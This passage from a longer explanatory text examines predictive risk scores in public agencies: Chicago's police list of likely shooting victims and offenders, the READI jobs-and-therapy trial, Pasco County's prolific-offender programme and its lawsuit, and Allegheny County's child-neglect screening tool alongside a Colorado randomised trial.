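More contact with the police might also have led to more arrests. Listed people were about 50 percent more likely to have a contact card, the form officers fill in after an encounter on the street. The evaluators used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through an intermediate step, and found that the extra contact accounted for hardly any of the extra shooting arrests.

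The most likely explanation came from the police, who told the evaluators that they looked at people on the list as possible suspects when there was a shooting. This practice would raise arrests of listed people without any change in how often they fired a gun. It would also have been tempting, because most shootings go unsolved. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports that police made an arrest in only 5 percent of Chicago's non-fatal shootings in 2016. Superintendent Eddie Johnson had denied that the police used the list to target people for arrest, according to a 2016 news story in the AI Incident Database.

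Saunders and colleagues thought this use of the list may have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators. They may be right, but they measured arrests rather than convictions, and being chosen as a likely victim is a weak reason to suspect someone of a crime. This use also made a feedback loop possible, because later versions of the model counted arrests for violence whether or not they led to a conviction, so a mistaken arrest would have raised the person's score.

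### The police reply and the end of the list

Five days after the study appeared, the Chicago Police Department responded in a news release, *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). (RAND is the research institute where the evaluators worked.) The department accepted that the first months had shown no benefit, but called the findings outdated. It was now using version 5, which it described as more than three times as accurate.

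The claim about accuracy is plausible. IIT reported that, under a later version, 29 percent of the 400 top-ranked people were involved in gun violence within 18 months. On the 2013 list, 6.8 percent were shot or arrested for a shooting within 12 months, or about 10 percent over 18 months at the same rate. However, the 29 percent figure came from the developers, and the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5.

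As a reply to the study, though, it missed the point. Saunders and colleagues had said plainly that they were not testing the model. They had tested what happened to people once the police put them on the list. Whether a forecast is informative and whether the response to it helps are separate questions, and the number of shootings a programme prevents depends on both:

shootings prevented = people reached × risk without the programme × share of that risk the programme removes

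People on Version 1 of the list were 233 times as likely to be killed as residents with no criminal record, but only about twice as likely as unlisted people with a link to a homicide victim. Their risk of being killed within a year was 0.7 percent. If commanders had known how to halve that risk, they would have prevented one or two deaths among the 426 people listed. With a model three times as accurate, they would have prevented four or five. A response that does not reduce the risk prevents no deaths however accurate the model is, and a better model does not make a harmful response safe.

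The department said that its response had improved too. It had some grounds to complain about the study, which was almost no test of whether the visits worked because less than 5 percent of the people in it were subject to the custom notifications. But the police had little evidence of their own. In early 2014 they reported that none of the 50 or so people visited in the first seven months had been arrested for a violent felony or was suspected in a shooting, according to the Associated Press (2014). They had no comparison group, and at the rate for the whole list, 50 people would have had about one arrest for a shooting in a full year, so the lack of any in seven months means little.

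The inspector general's review suggests that the department did not maintain the improved model either. The department stopped updating the scores for nearly two and a half years, starting in August 2016, the month of its reply. Some records showed crimes dated after the person's death. All sworn officers could look up the scores, but two commanders knew of no formal training. One commander guessed that 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, and a district intelligence officer said all of them were in gangs. In the department's own data, the share was 16 percent. An officer who believed such claims would wrongly read most people's scores as evidence of gang membership.

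Senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access to the scores, but the sheriff's office did, and the police sometimes sent scores to prosecutors and the mayor's office. The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal funding ended. By then it had received $3.8 million in grants but still had not obtained the algorithm from IIT.

### READI Chicago: a job and therapy

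The Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI), which began in Chicago in 2017, used similar records in offering men in five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods 18 months of paid work and cognitive behavioural therapy. The work paid at least $11 an hour. The therapy trains people to notice and change the thoughts that lead them into trouble, and each session earned a $25 gift card. Men could turn the offer down. Heartland Alliance, an anti-poverty charity, ran the programme with local organisations.

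An algorithm picked some of the men in the study from police records of arrests and victimisation, outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods recommended others, and a smaller group came from men leaving jail or prison. Bhatt and colleagues then randomly assigned 2,456 men to an offer or a control group, so they did not need the weighting that Saunders and colleagues used.

The men referred were in great danger. Over the next 20 months there were 11 shooting and homicide victimisations for every 100 men in the control group. That was 52 times the rate for the average Chicagoan, and 2.7 times the rate for other men aged 18 to 34 in the same neighbourhoods. The second comparison is the better test of the referrals, because young men in these neighbourhoods were already at much higher risk than the average Chicagoan.

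The algorithm's forecasts were informative but too low. It predicted that 11.4 percent of the men would be victims of a violent gun crime, or arrested for one, within 18 months, but about 16 percent of the controls were. It predicted a risk of 14 percent for the men it selected and 9 percent for those the outreach workers chose, yet the two groups had similar rates of gun violence. The outreach workers evidently knew things that were not in the police records, such as who was currently involved in a dispute.

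The effect of the programme is less certain. The researchers chose their main outcome in advance, an index that gave equal weight to three measures of serious violence. The table shows estimates for men who took part. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the programme had no effect. All p-values except the first are adjusted for the number of tests.

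| Outcome over 20 months | All participants | Participants referred by outreach workers |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index | −0.049 standard deviations (p = 0.26) | −0.13 standard deviations (p = 0.03) |
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | −65% (p = 0.13) | −79% (p = 0.03) |
| Shooting and homicide victimisations | −12% (p = 0.8) | −43% (p = 0.08) |
| Arrests for other serious violence | +11% (p = 0.7) | Small fall, very uncertain |

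READI did not show a reduction in violence on its main test. The fall in shooting arrests is large but comes from few cases, about 2.2 fewer for every 100 participants. Arrests are a poor measure of shootings when police solve so few, but the problem is less serious here than with the police list because READI gave detectives no new list of suspects. A fall in arrests is therefore more likely to reflect a change in the men's behavior.

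Bhatt and colleagues still make a reasonable case for the programme, because shootings cost society so much that preventing a few would pay for a great deal of therapy. They weighted each crime by its social cost and estimated savings of $182,000 to $916,000 per participant, against a programme cost of about $52,000. The estimated saving was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but its size depends heavily on the monetary value assigned to a life and on how many undetected crimes are assumed for each arrest. A city deciding whether to fund a similar programme might accept this evidence, since little is known to work better. Funding one would be a gamble, but a better one than giving commanders a list with no plan.

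The best results were among men whom outreach workers had referred and the algorithm also rated as high risk. High-risk men picked only by the algorithm showed no similar improvement, so a high score alone did not identify who would benefit. The researchers call this finding exploratory and cannot fully explain it. Only 37 percent of the men picked by the algorithm started the programme, largely because nobody could find many of them to offer them a place. Among men referred by outreach workers, 78 percent started.

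## Pasco County's list of expected offenders

Chris Nocco began a programme called intelligence-led policing after he became sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, in 2011, and from 2015 his analysts kept a list of "prolific offenders". The sheriff's office told deputies to keep visiting the people on the list and to arrest them for any crime they committed, whereas Chicago's police commanders received names with few instructions. By September 2020 the office had targeted almost 1,000 people, at least one in ten of them under 18, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted*. Deputies had made more than 12,500 checks.

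### Points for arrests and suspicions

The office described its scoring in a 2018 manual, which CAIR Florida, a civil rights group, attached to its *Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2022). To qualify, a person needed at least two arrests for certain crimes, mainly violent offences and the "Big 4" (vehicle theft and burglary of cars, homes and businesses). A computer then added up points for the previous three years.

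| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Arrest for a violent crime with a gun, or for homicide, racketeering or human trafficking | 5 |
| Arrest for another violent crime, or for a Big 4 crime with a gun or aggravating circumstances | 4 |
| Arrest for any other Big 4 crime | 3 |
| Arrest for grand theft, most drug offences or less serious violence | 2 |
| Arrest for anything else | 1 |
| Suspicion of an offence in the first four rows | Half the points for an arrest |

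Missed court dates and breaches of probation raised the score by an unspecified amount. So did appearing in five or more crime reports as a witness, a victim or the person who called the police. Being an active gang member added 10 percent to the total.

An arrest added to a person's score even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and so did a suspicion that led to no arrest. Convictions did not affect the score. Someone with two burglary arrests had six points, and if the police suspected the same person of four other burglaries, the score doubled to 12.

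Pasco's scoring was as simple as Kentucky's pretrial table, and a count of recent arrests is probably a fair guide to who will be arrested next. But Pasco's points did not correspond to any stated probability, so nobody could check whether the scores were calibrated. The manual gives no evidence for the weights. It says that past behaviour "may or may not predict future behavior", but elsewhere describes a prolific offender as someone "not likely to reform".

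About 1,800 people qualified each quarter, and the office concentrated on the top 100. Because it used a ranking instead of a threshold, the list would have been full however little crime there was. Analysts reviewed the names by hand and could remove someone, such as a teenager whose arrests all came from one incident. Deputies could not add names, but analysts and commanders also chose "Top 5" offenders in each district, and the manual sets no scoring rule for that choice.

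A separate scheme rated middle and high school pupils using data from the school district and the state's child welfare department. In *Cair Florida, Inc. v. Nocco, Sheriff of Pasco County*, Judge Northcutt (2025) listed the factors, which included grades, absences, custody disputes and the number of "delinquent friends". Physical and sexual abuse were also factors, so being a victim could move a child closer to the list.

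The stated aim was to help children "destined to a life of crime" before they became prolific offenders. Police officers based in schools were supposed to arrange support for them, but the manual also told them to visit the homes of the most at-risk pupils and look for further risk factors. Northcutt cites a newspaper report that the children and their parents did not know about the scheme.

### The Wojtecki family

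Rio Wojtecki was 15 when the office named him a Top 5 offender in September 2019. Almost a year earlier, deputies had arrested him for sneaking into carports with a friend and stealing motorised bicycles. He already had a state probation officer. Over the next few months, deputies went to his home at least 21 times and looked for him at his mother's workplace, a friend's house and his gym.

The manual required only one visit a quarter to each prolific offender. It also encouraged deputies to use the visits to find out who else was committing crimes. More than once, the deputies acknowledged that Rio was staying out of trouble, and they mostly questioned him about his friends.

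One night deputies came when only Rio's older sisters were at home. KayLee, who was 19, told them that Rio was with their mother and went back inside. A deputy pounded on the door and shouted that she was "about to have some issues". He threatened to cite her for not displaying a house number unless she let them search for Rio. She insisted that the number was on the mailbox, but eventually let a deputy in. A few months later, deputies ticketed KayLee's mother, Denice, for missing house numbers and for keeping a car that no longer ran outside the house. Denice had to appear in court and was fined a total of $100.

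Both women came under pressure because Rio was a target, though neither was a target herself. In *Read the Pasco Sheriff's Office response to our investigation*, published by the Tampa Bay Times, the office defended its choice of Rio by saying he belonged to a gang and a criminal network. Rio and his mother denied that he was in a gang. The office would not give its evidence, which it called "active criminal intelligence", so the family had nothing specific to respond to.

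Deputies arrested the father of one boy on the list. They had seen the boy through a window of his home, with a teenage friend who was smoking a cigarette. The boys refused to come out, and the father, Robert Jones, would not make them. "We couldn't get the kids," Royce Rodgers, a former corporal, told the newspaper. "So we arrested the dad." Prosecutors dropped the charges, but nine days later deputies arrested Jones again, for missing a hearing about a code citation that he said he had never received. He eventually moved his family to a motel.

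Rodgers also said that deputies measured the grass with a tape measure at homes where people would not cooperate. He was suing the office, which said he was responsible for any breach of procedure in the Jones case. But the office's internal records support much of his account. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) quotes an email in which a deputy said the aim was for people "to move away or go to prison". A colleague said his most significant achievement at work was helping to get people evicted from thirteen addresses, and his supervisor praised him.

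The office answered that it was enforcing the law against people with long criminal histories. Jones's son, for example, had been arrested in nine cases in less than a year. It also argued that seven complaints about citations, out of 12,000 checks, were only 0.06 percent. That comparison is misleading because deputies visited the same people repeatedly, and about 200 addresses had more than ten visits. The newspaper interviewed 24 families, and nine said deputies had cited them or threatened to. But it had sought out many of the most-visited homes, so these families do not represent the whole programme either. Two parents said they were grateful for the deputies' help.

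Nocco credited the programme with a 35.6 percent fall in property crime from 2011 to 2019. The Tampa Bay Times found similar falls in the seven largest nearby police jurisdictions. The sheriff's office replied that several of those agencies also practised intelligence-led policing, so the newspaper asked them about it. One said it identified prolific offenders and sometimes checked on them, but four said they did not use algorithms to choose priority offenders. Violent crime per resident fell in all seven jurisdictions but rose by 8 percent in the sheriff's, or by 4 percent according to the office's county-wide figures. As with Chicago's list, there is no good evidence that Pasco's list made anyone safer.

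### How a visit could raise a score

Visits could also keep people on the list. Under the manual's zero-tolerance policy, deputies were to arrest a prolific offender for conduct that might have earned someone else a warning. Even a minor arrest added a point and made the person's latest arrest more recent, which the office also considered. If deputies noticed something suspicious, they could name the person as a suspect, which added points without an arrest. Outside one young offender's house, they saw an orange mountain bike and checked whether anyone had reported one like it stolen. Nobody had, but they would not have checked a neighbour's identical bike.

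The office dealt with a small part of this problem by counting only the most serious charge from each arrest, because some officers bring more charges than others. This did not correct for how often deputies went to a home looking for a reason to make an arrest. Those visits created a feedback loop, although nobody has shown how many people it kept on the list.

According to the office, people who stopped offending could come off the list within 90 days. It took much longer for Dalanea Taylor, whom deputies had arrested 14 times when she was a teenager. On New Year's Day 2018, when she had been out of prison for nine months without another arrest, deputies said they would keep monitoring her for a "couple of years". The office classed her as a prolific offender until 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2024) in the case she later brought.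 By then her last arrests, in 2016, were becoming too old for the three-year count.

### The right to knock on a door

Taylor, Jones and two mothers of listed sons, Tammy Heilman and Darlene Deegan, sued the sheriff in March 2021. They argued that the visits violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures. They also argued that the office violated the First Amendment by interfering with their family relationships when it punished parents for what their children did. Finally, they argued that being on the list amounted to a form of probation, and that the office violated the Fourteenth Amendment by imposing it without formal notice or a hearing.

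Judge Steven Merryday refused to dismiss the case that August, according to *Pasco Families Win Round One in Lawsuit Challenging Predictive Policing Program* (2021) from the Institute for Justice, which represented the plaintiffs. He did dismiss a claim of unequal treatment.

The Fourth Amendment claim depended on how far an officer may go without a warrant. Police can walk up to a front door and knock even if they suspect nobody, because by custom residents let any visitor do so. The Supreme Court described the limits of this implied licence in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013). A visitor may take the front path, knock, wait briefly and then leave unless invited to stay. Police also need a legitimate purpose. If a reasonable person would not feel free to end the conversation, it is no longer voluntary and the officers need a legal justification.

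Some visits appear to have exceeded those limits. Wilson describes a video in which deputies walk around to the back of a plaintiff's house late at night, knock on his window and tell him to come out for a citation. In June 2018, deputies climbed over part of Deegan's fence, which had a no-trespassing sign. One log entry recorded this as a prolific offender check. The sheriff's lawyers replied in *Defendant Sheriff Nocco's Second Amended Motion for Summary Judgment on All Claims* (2023) that the deputies had good grounds to arrest her son for stealing a kayak.

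Because the plaintiffs had sued Nocco in his official capacity, they had to show that a policy or settled custom of his office caused the violations, not just that a few visits went too far. In his defence, Nocco's lawyers argued that no written policy governed how deputies should behave during a check, and that the checks were "all over the map" in length, intensity and manner.

Both sides asked Merryday to decide the case without a trial. In August 2024 he ruled that a trial was needed on the Fourth Amendment claim, the parents' First Amendment claim and the claim about notice and hearings, because the facts were in dispute. For example, deputies had sometimes apologised for the visits, the plaintiffs had sometimes seemed at ease, and some visits had followed calls about crimes within the families.

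Merryday ruled for the sheriff on other points. Taylor could not sue over the damage to her relationship with a family friend she had lived with, and Heilman could not use the case to undermine her convictions from two arrests. He also rejected the argument that the programme was so arbitrary that no procedure could have made it lawful, finding that the plaintiffs bore some responsibility for each citation.

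Sheriff Nocco had argued that there was nothing left to forbid because checks had fallen from 229 in 2021 to two in 2022. Merryday disagreed because Nocco could easily resume them. In January 2023 the office had started a new programme for "focused offenders", which used no scores and permitted checks but not random ones.

### What the sheriff conceded

The parties settled in December 2024, just before trial. In the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), they agreed that deputies had made checks at the plaintiffs' homes that exceeded the implied licence, "including visits at night". They also agreed that checks had "directly and substantially" interfered with family association and had interfered with the plaintiffs' liberty interests. The plaintiffs received $105,000 from a sheriffs' risk fund. Nocco promised not to resume a substantially similar process of designating prolific offenders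 and making repeated visits without suspicion, and the court kept the power to enforce this promise.

The two sides described the settlement differently. Wilson wrote for the Institute for Justice that the sheriff had admitted violating the Constitution. The sheriff's office called the settlement "strictly a financial decision" and said a court had found its written policies constitutional, according to FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*.

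The office's claim about the court is partly right. Merryday found that the manual was not unconstitutional on its face, meaning that its text did not require deputies to break the law. But he left open whether the programme was unconstitutional as deputies carried it out, and the settlement repeats both points. The sheriff's statement omits that this second question, the main one, was still awaiting trial.

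The Institute for Justice also claimed somewhat too much, since the sheriff expressly denied liability. Still, his concessions were significant. He conceded "direct and substantial" interference, which was the test Merryday had applied to the First Amendment claim, and he conceded exceeding the implied licence, which was central to the Fourth Amendment claim. His concession on due process was weaker, because a state can lawfully interfere with someone's liberty if it follows fair procedures, and the agreement does not specify what notice or hearing the plaintiffs should have had.

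No court ruled after a trial that any of this was unlawful, so the settlement sets no precedent for other police forces. It also does little to restrict prediction. Nocco gave up a process that combined a list with repeated visits, but the agreement does not mention the scoring of schoolchildren. A police force that scored people but visited them only when it suspected a particular crime would face a different legal argument.

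### Two years without the records

The public had trouble checking who was on the lists. In April 2021 CAIR Florida, the state branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, requested anonymized data on the race, age and scores of the people on them. The office refused to release any of it, although it had already given the Tampa Bay Times about 1,000 names from the prolific offender list.

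The sheriff's office argued, among other things, that the data was criminal intelligence about an "identifiable" group because everyone in the group was on the list. Northcutt called this circular. By the same reasoning, he wrote, the office could have put every resident of Pasco County in the pool and kept the information secret. He also rejected the claim that the lists were part of a criminal investigation, since they were meant to predict offenders, not to investigate a specific act.

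The office agreed to release the records in spring 2023, after announcing that the programme had ended. In May 2025 Northcutt and two other appeal judges ruled that the office had broken public records law by withholding the records entirely when it could have blacked out the confidential parts. They ordered it to pay CAIR's legal fees.

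## Allegheny County's score for child neglect reports

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a risk score for families called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Since August 2016, staff on its child protection hotline have used the score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. The county has been far more open about its score than Pasco's sheriff, who withheld the records of his lists for two years. The county has published evaluations, disclosed a software fault and given researchers its data. Few government risk scores have been studied as much, and much of the research is favourable.

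### From a phone call to a court order

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse as the state defines it, including physical and sexual abuse. Hotline staff can decide whether to investigate other reports, most of which concern neglect. The score plays a part only in these decisions, which covered 85 percent of the 93,650 reports that Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan analysed in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026).

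Before 2016 the hotline's screeners relied on their own judgment. They could look up a family's history in the county's databases, but they had little guidance on how to use it, and they almost never found out what happened to a family afterwards. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. (Risk here presumably means the score that the tool would have given.)

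Analysts built the first model from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014, choosing its inputs from 800 variables. According to Liu and colleagues, the county's data warehouse links 21 sources, including child protection records, publicly funded mental health and addiction services, and jail bookings. Race is not an input.

For each child in the household, the model estimates the probability that a court will order the child removed from home within two years if the county investigates. It then converts the estimates to a scale from 1 to 20, with each step covering about 5 percent of children. A score of 20 puts a child in roughly the top 5 percent, but removal may still be unlikely. The screener sees only the highest score in the household, so a family with many children has more chances of getting a high score.

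If that score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number. The system then recommends investigation by default, and dismissing the report requires a supervisor's override. Since late 2018 the county has also had a default recommendation to dismiss some reports, which currently applies if the score is 12 or less and no child is under seven.

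After this decision the score has no formal role. An investigator from a regional office visits the home and talks to people such as teachers and relatives. The investigator cannot see the score and has to finish within 60 days. The investigator and a supervisor then decide whether to open a case, which can lead to monitoring, voluntary or compulsory services, or a request to remove the child. Only a court can order a removal, and it does so if there are imminent and unresolved concerns about the child's safety.

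From 2010 to September 2019, the county investigated 44 percent of neglect reports, and a removal followed within three months in 9 percent of the investigated cases. An investigation is coercive even when the family keeps its children. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that investigations can be intrusive and traumatic, and parents know that the investigator could ask a judge to remove their children.

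### Predicting what the authorities will do

Most neglect happens out of sight, so the county needed a recorded event to stand in for it. The first version of the tool predicted two such events, a child's removal and another call to the hotline, and displayed whichever score was higher. The county later dropped the hotline prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, such as repeated calls from a hostile neighbour.

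Removal is a better proxy outcome because it requires an investigator's findings and a judge's order. But it is still an action by the authorities, and it happens only if somebody reports the child, a screener sends an investigator, the investigator seeks removal and the judge agrees. If the county never investigated a child who was being harmed, the data will probably show no removal, and the model will treat the case as safe. And if officials remove children more readily from some families than from others where the danger is the same, the model will learn to give those families higher scores.

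Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a Michigan study that found calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Leaving race out of the model's inputs does not remove such a disparity from the outcome the model is trained to predict.

*AI Mismatches* (2025) points to another difficulty. The score predicts risk over the next two years, while hotline staff focus on whether the child is safe now. A family with a long history can get a high score after a trivial new complaint, and a family with no history can get a low one after an alarming complaint.

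Removal tracks real harm to some extent. In Colorado, where an agency uses a similar score, children with higher scores later had more of the hospital visits that doctors associate with maltreatment. Hospitals, not the agency, keep the records of those visits. Allegheny has also blocked the most obvious feedback loop by hiding the score from investigators, who might otherwise seek removal because the number was high. A weaker loop remains because each investigation adds to the family's child protection record, which feeds into the next score.

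### Racial gaps before and after the tool

About 13.5 percent of the county's residents are Black, but about half of the reports to its child protection office involve a Black child. Many people feared that a model trained on such records would make this inequality worse. Rittenhouse and colleagues tested this by comparing 79,725 neglect reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Before the county introduced the tool, screeners investigated reports involving Black children at a rate 10.9 percentage points higher than reports involving only white children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Part of the original gap reflected differences in the reports. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, children and callers, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and 3.1 points smaller afterwards, a drop of nearly half.

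The gap shrank most among reports scoring 18 to 20, falling by 6 points, or about two-thirds. The default for most of these reports is to investigate, and Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that this default left less room for bias. The improvement lasted in this group, but across all reports the gap fell sharply in the year the county introduced the tool and then partly came back.

In a before-and-after comparison, some other change in the county can look like an effect of the tool. For removals, the researchers could check for this by comparing neglect reports with abuse reports, all of which the county investigates regardless of the score. A new policy or a change in judges' attitudes should have affected removals after both kinds of report. The gap between Black and white children in removals within three months barely changed for abuse reports. For neglect reports, the gap had been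 3.5 percentage points, and it narrowed by 1.7 points more than it did for abuse reports, or 48 percent of the original gap.

The result for removals is less certain than the one for screening. It is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and a 95 percent interval calculated from the published standard error runs from a reduction of 3.5 points to almost no change. The unadjusted figures do suggest that the gap narrowed mostly because Black children were removed less often. Removals fell by about 1.4 points in neglect reports involving Black children and rose by about 0.5 points in other neglect reports.

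An agency can narrow a gap and still do harm if it misses more children in danger or visits more families without good reason. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a dismissed report as a false negative if a court removed a child within six months. They counted false positives in two ways, as investigations with no removal within six months and as investigations that confirmed none of the allegations.

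| Per 1,000 neglect reports | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed, but a removal followed | 30 | 27 | 15 | 12 |
| Investigated, no removal followed | 428 | 412 | 370 | 356 |
| Investigated, no allegation confirmed | 248 | 202 | 217 | 178 |

Every figure fell, and a general trend is unlikely to explain the drop, because false positives in abuse reports rose over the same period. The researchers could not run the same check on false negatives because the county dismisses no abuse reports.

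Among the highest-scoring reports, the county missed fewer removals but also carried out more investigations that led to no removal, as one would expect when investigation is the default. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that catching severe cases is worth the extra visits, some of which may have helped the family anyway. Their argument is plausible, but it treats a removal as proof that the child was in danger, which they admit is not always true, so the evaluation shares the weakness of the proxy outcome.

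Two of the three authors, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, built the tool under contract to the county. Both still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data analytics consultancy. They disclose all this, and the article went through a journal's review, but these ties are a good reason to want independent evidence.

The county's web summary, *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, reports that the tool cut the gap in investigations by 83 percent among the highest-risk reports and the gap in removals after an investigation by 73 percent. Those figures come from a 2023 draft of the same study. The comparable results in the final article are 65 and 48 percent, and these published numbers are the better ones to use.

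The county also hired two Stanford University researchers, whose findings are more mixed. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 34,000 children reported after the tool was fully in place with about 31,000 reported before. Investigations became better targeted, in that more of them led to further action or were followed by another report within 60 days. Part of this gain faded, and it faded faster for Black children. Dismissals may have become slightly less accurate. The rate of investigation had been falling, and the tool and its accompanying policies stopped the decline, especially for Black children and teenagers.

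One of the county's aims was to make screeners more consistent. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change in consistency among the 11 screeners who handled many reports in both periods. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 29 screeners and found that racial gaps came to vary less from screener to screener. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things and a sample of 11 is too small to detect a modest improvement.

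A second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), examined a newer version of the model using about 20,000 children reported between October 2019 and March 2021. Investigations rose by about 2 points, almost entirely because of the high-risk protocol. Removals within 180 days of an investigation fell by 2.7 points. They also fell by 1.5 points after abuse reports, where the score was not used, so perhaps only the remaining 1.2 points were related to the tool. Most racial differences narrowed, but some widened. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of other policy changes, or work out what would have happened without COVID-19.

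### When the screen displayed the wrong score

Soon after the launch, a software fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so screeners sometimes saw incorrect scores. Most of the errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions to find out whether screeners had noticed the errors.

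When an error made a report's displayed score too low, screeners often investigated anyway. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the rest. They were apparently right to do so, since more than half of the investigations in the first group led the county to open a case for services, compared with 15 percent of those in the second.

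Screeners were worse at spotting errors that exaggerated a risk. Except at the top of the scale, an inflated score made little difference to how often they investigated. At the top, the tool sometimes displayed the default recommendation to investigate by mistake. Screeners rejected many of these mistaken defaults but still investigated 57 percent of the families, compared with 66 percent of all families with that recommendation and about 45 percent of families overall.

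De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners did as well as they did because they could still open the underlying records, which were correct, and because they had learned the job before there was a score. A screener hired today has never screened reports without the score and may find it harder to tell when it is wrong.

Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed the county's screeners for a 2022 study, which the county's review of the research summarises. The screeners did not know which data went into the score or how much each item counted. Some reran the tool with slightly different entries to see how the score changed. Some felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. The county has since promised a training module on how the tool works.

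According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that decisions based on the tool's predictions alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding the predictions. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to decide by itself.

They are right about that, but the two studies do not conflict. Cheng's team compared people using the tool with the tool alone, and Rittenhouse's team compared people using the tool with people working without it. In both comparisons, the decisions of people using the tool were less unequal. An agency that automated the decision to save money would lose the reduction in inequality that Cheng's team credited to the staff.

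### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills assigned the score at random in their trial, which none of the Allegheny studies could do. The trial ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children from 2,832 reports. Families stayed in their assigned group, with or without scores, if they were reported again.

Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. One member looked up the score after the team had heard the whole allegation. The teams did not have to use the score, but their notes show they consulted it in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could.

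Vaithianathan and colleagues had also built this model, using a narrower set of data than Allegheny's. It relied mainly on the family's history with child protection and left out race, ethnicity and disability. It also left out the new allegation, so the team always had important information that the model didn't use. The screen showed the estimated probability of removal within two years, which was 14 percent for a score of 15 and 48 percent for a score of 20, the highest possible.

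Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21 percent, from about 17 to 13 for every 100 children. The p-value is 0.068, and the 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from a 43 percent fall to a 2 percent rise. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. Admissions that doctors explicitly coded as maltreatment were so rare that the trial provides almost no evidence about them.

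The clearest difference was among the children who fared worst. In the control group, 1.5 percent of children fell into the top 1 percent of the harm index, and access to the score cut that share by about 60 percent. The researchers had not planned this test, so the result deserves some caution, but it is consistent with the other results.

The teams did not investigate more families, so the benefit must have come from better choices about which ones to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6 percent when it had not. The children whose cases the teams dismissed also had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty about what was happening.

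This trial is better evidence than anything from Allegheny because the groups were assigned at random and hospitals recorded the outcomes, but it is only one trial and its p-values are borderline. Grimon and Mills also had to correct earlier drafts. A software problem had made the reduction in health gaps between disadvantaged children and others look highly significant, but in the current version the reduction is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The county's 2024 review of the research still relies on a 2022 draft for its claim that the Colorado tool cut the racial gap in injury admissions by 56 percent. The trial is also part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead.

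The Colorado agency gave its teams a score but no default decision. Grimon and Mills concluded that requiring an investigation above some threshold would have added little protection for children. Among children with a score of 20 whose cases the teams dismissed, later harm was far above average when teams lacked the score, but only slightly above average when they had it. Teams with the score were already finding most of the children whom a mandate would have caught. Ranking families by score alone would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families.

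*Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) provides evidence in favor of the default in Allegheny's high-risk protocol. It compares children just above and just below the protocol's threshold. Their families are nearly identical, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the default. Children just above it had fewer injuries and more preventive medical care in the following two months. Screeners also had scores for the families just below the threshold, which suggests that the default protected some children whom the score alone would not have. Allegheny's screeners do not deliberate in teams of five, which may be why a default helps there.

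The same study found that an investigation made a parent more likely to go to jail. The researchers take this as a sign that investigators uncover crimes in the home. Jail is also a serious consequence for the family, and the score is not designed to predict it. A county that sets a default based on a reduction in injuries should also count the parents who are jailed.

### Poverty, disability and records that never expire

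Marissa Gerchick and colleagues at the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group published the most detailed criticism of the tool in *The Devil is in the Details* (2023). They argued that design choices that look technical, such as which records to include, are value judgments that people could reasonably object to.

Poverty is the main example. Liu and colleagues summarise the argument that using records from public programmes directs more scrutiny at poor families, because people may appear in those records mostly because they are poor. The county's data warehouse includes a parent's psychiatric treatment if it was at public expense, but not if the parent paid a private psychiatrist. The critics also object that old records still affect the score. A parent who was once in jail or in treatment cannot change that, much as Louisiana's prisoners could not change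 their age at first arrest.

Using information about disability raises a legal problem as well as a moral one, because American law restricts discrimination by public bodies against disabled people. Liu and colleagues mention reports that the tool was under legal scrutiny for using such information.

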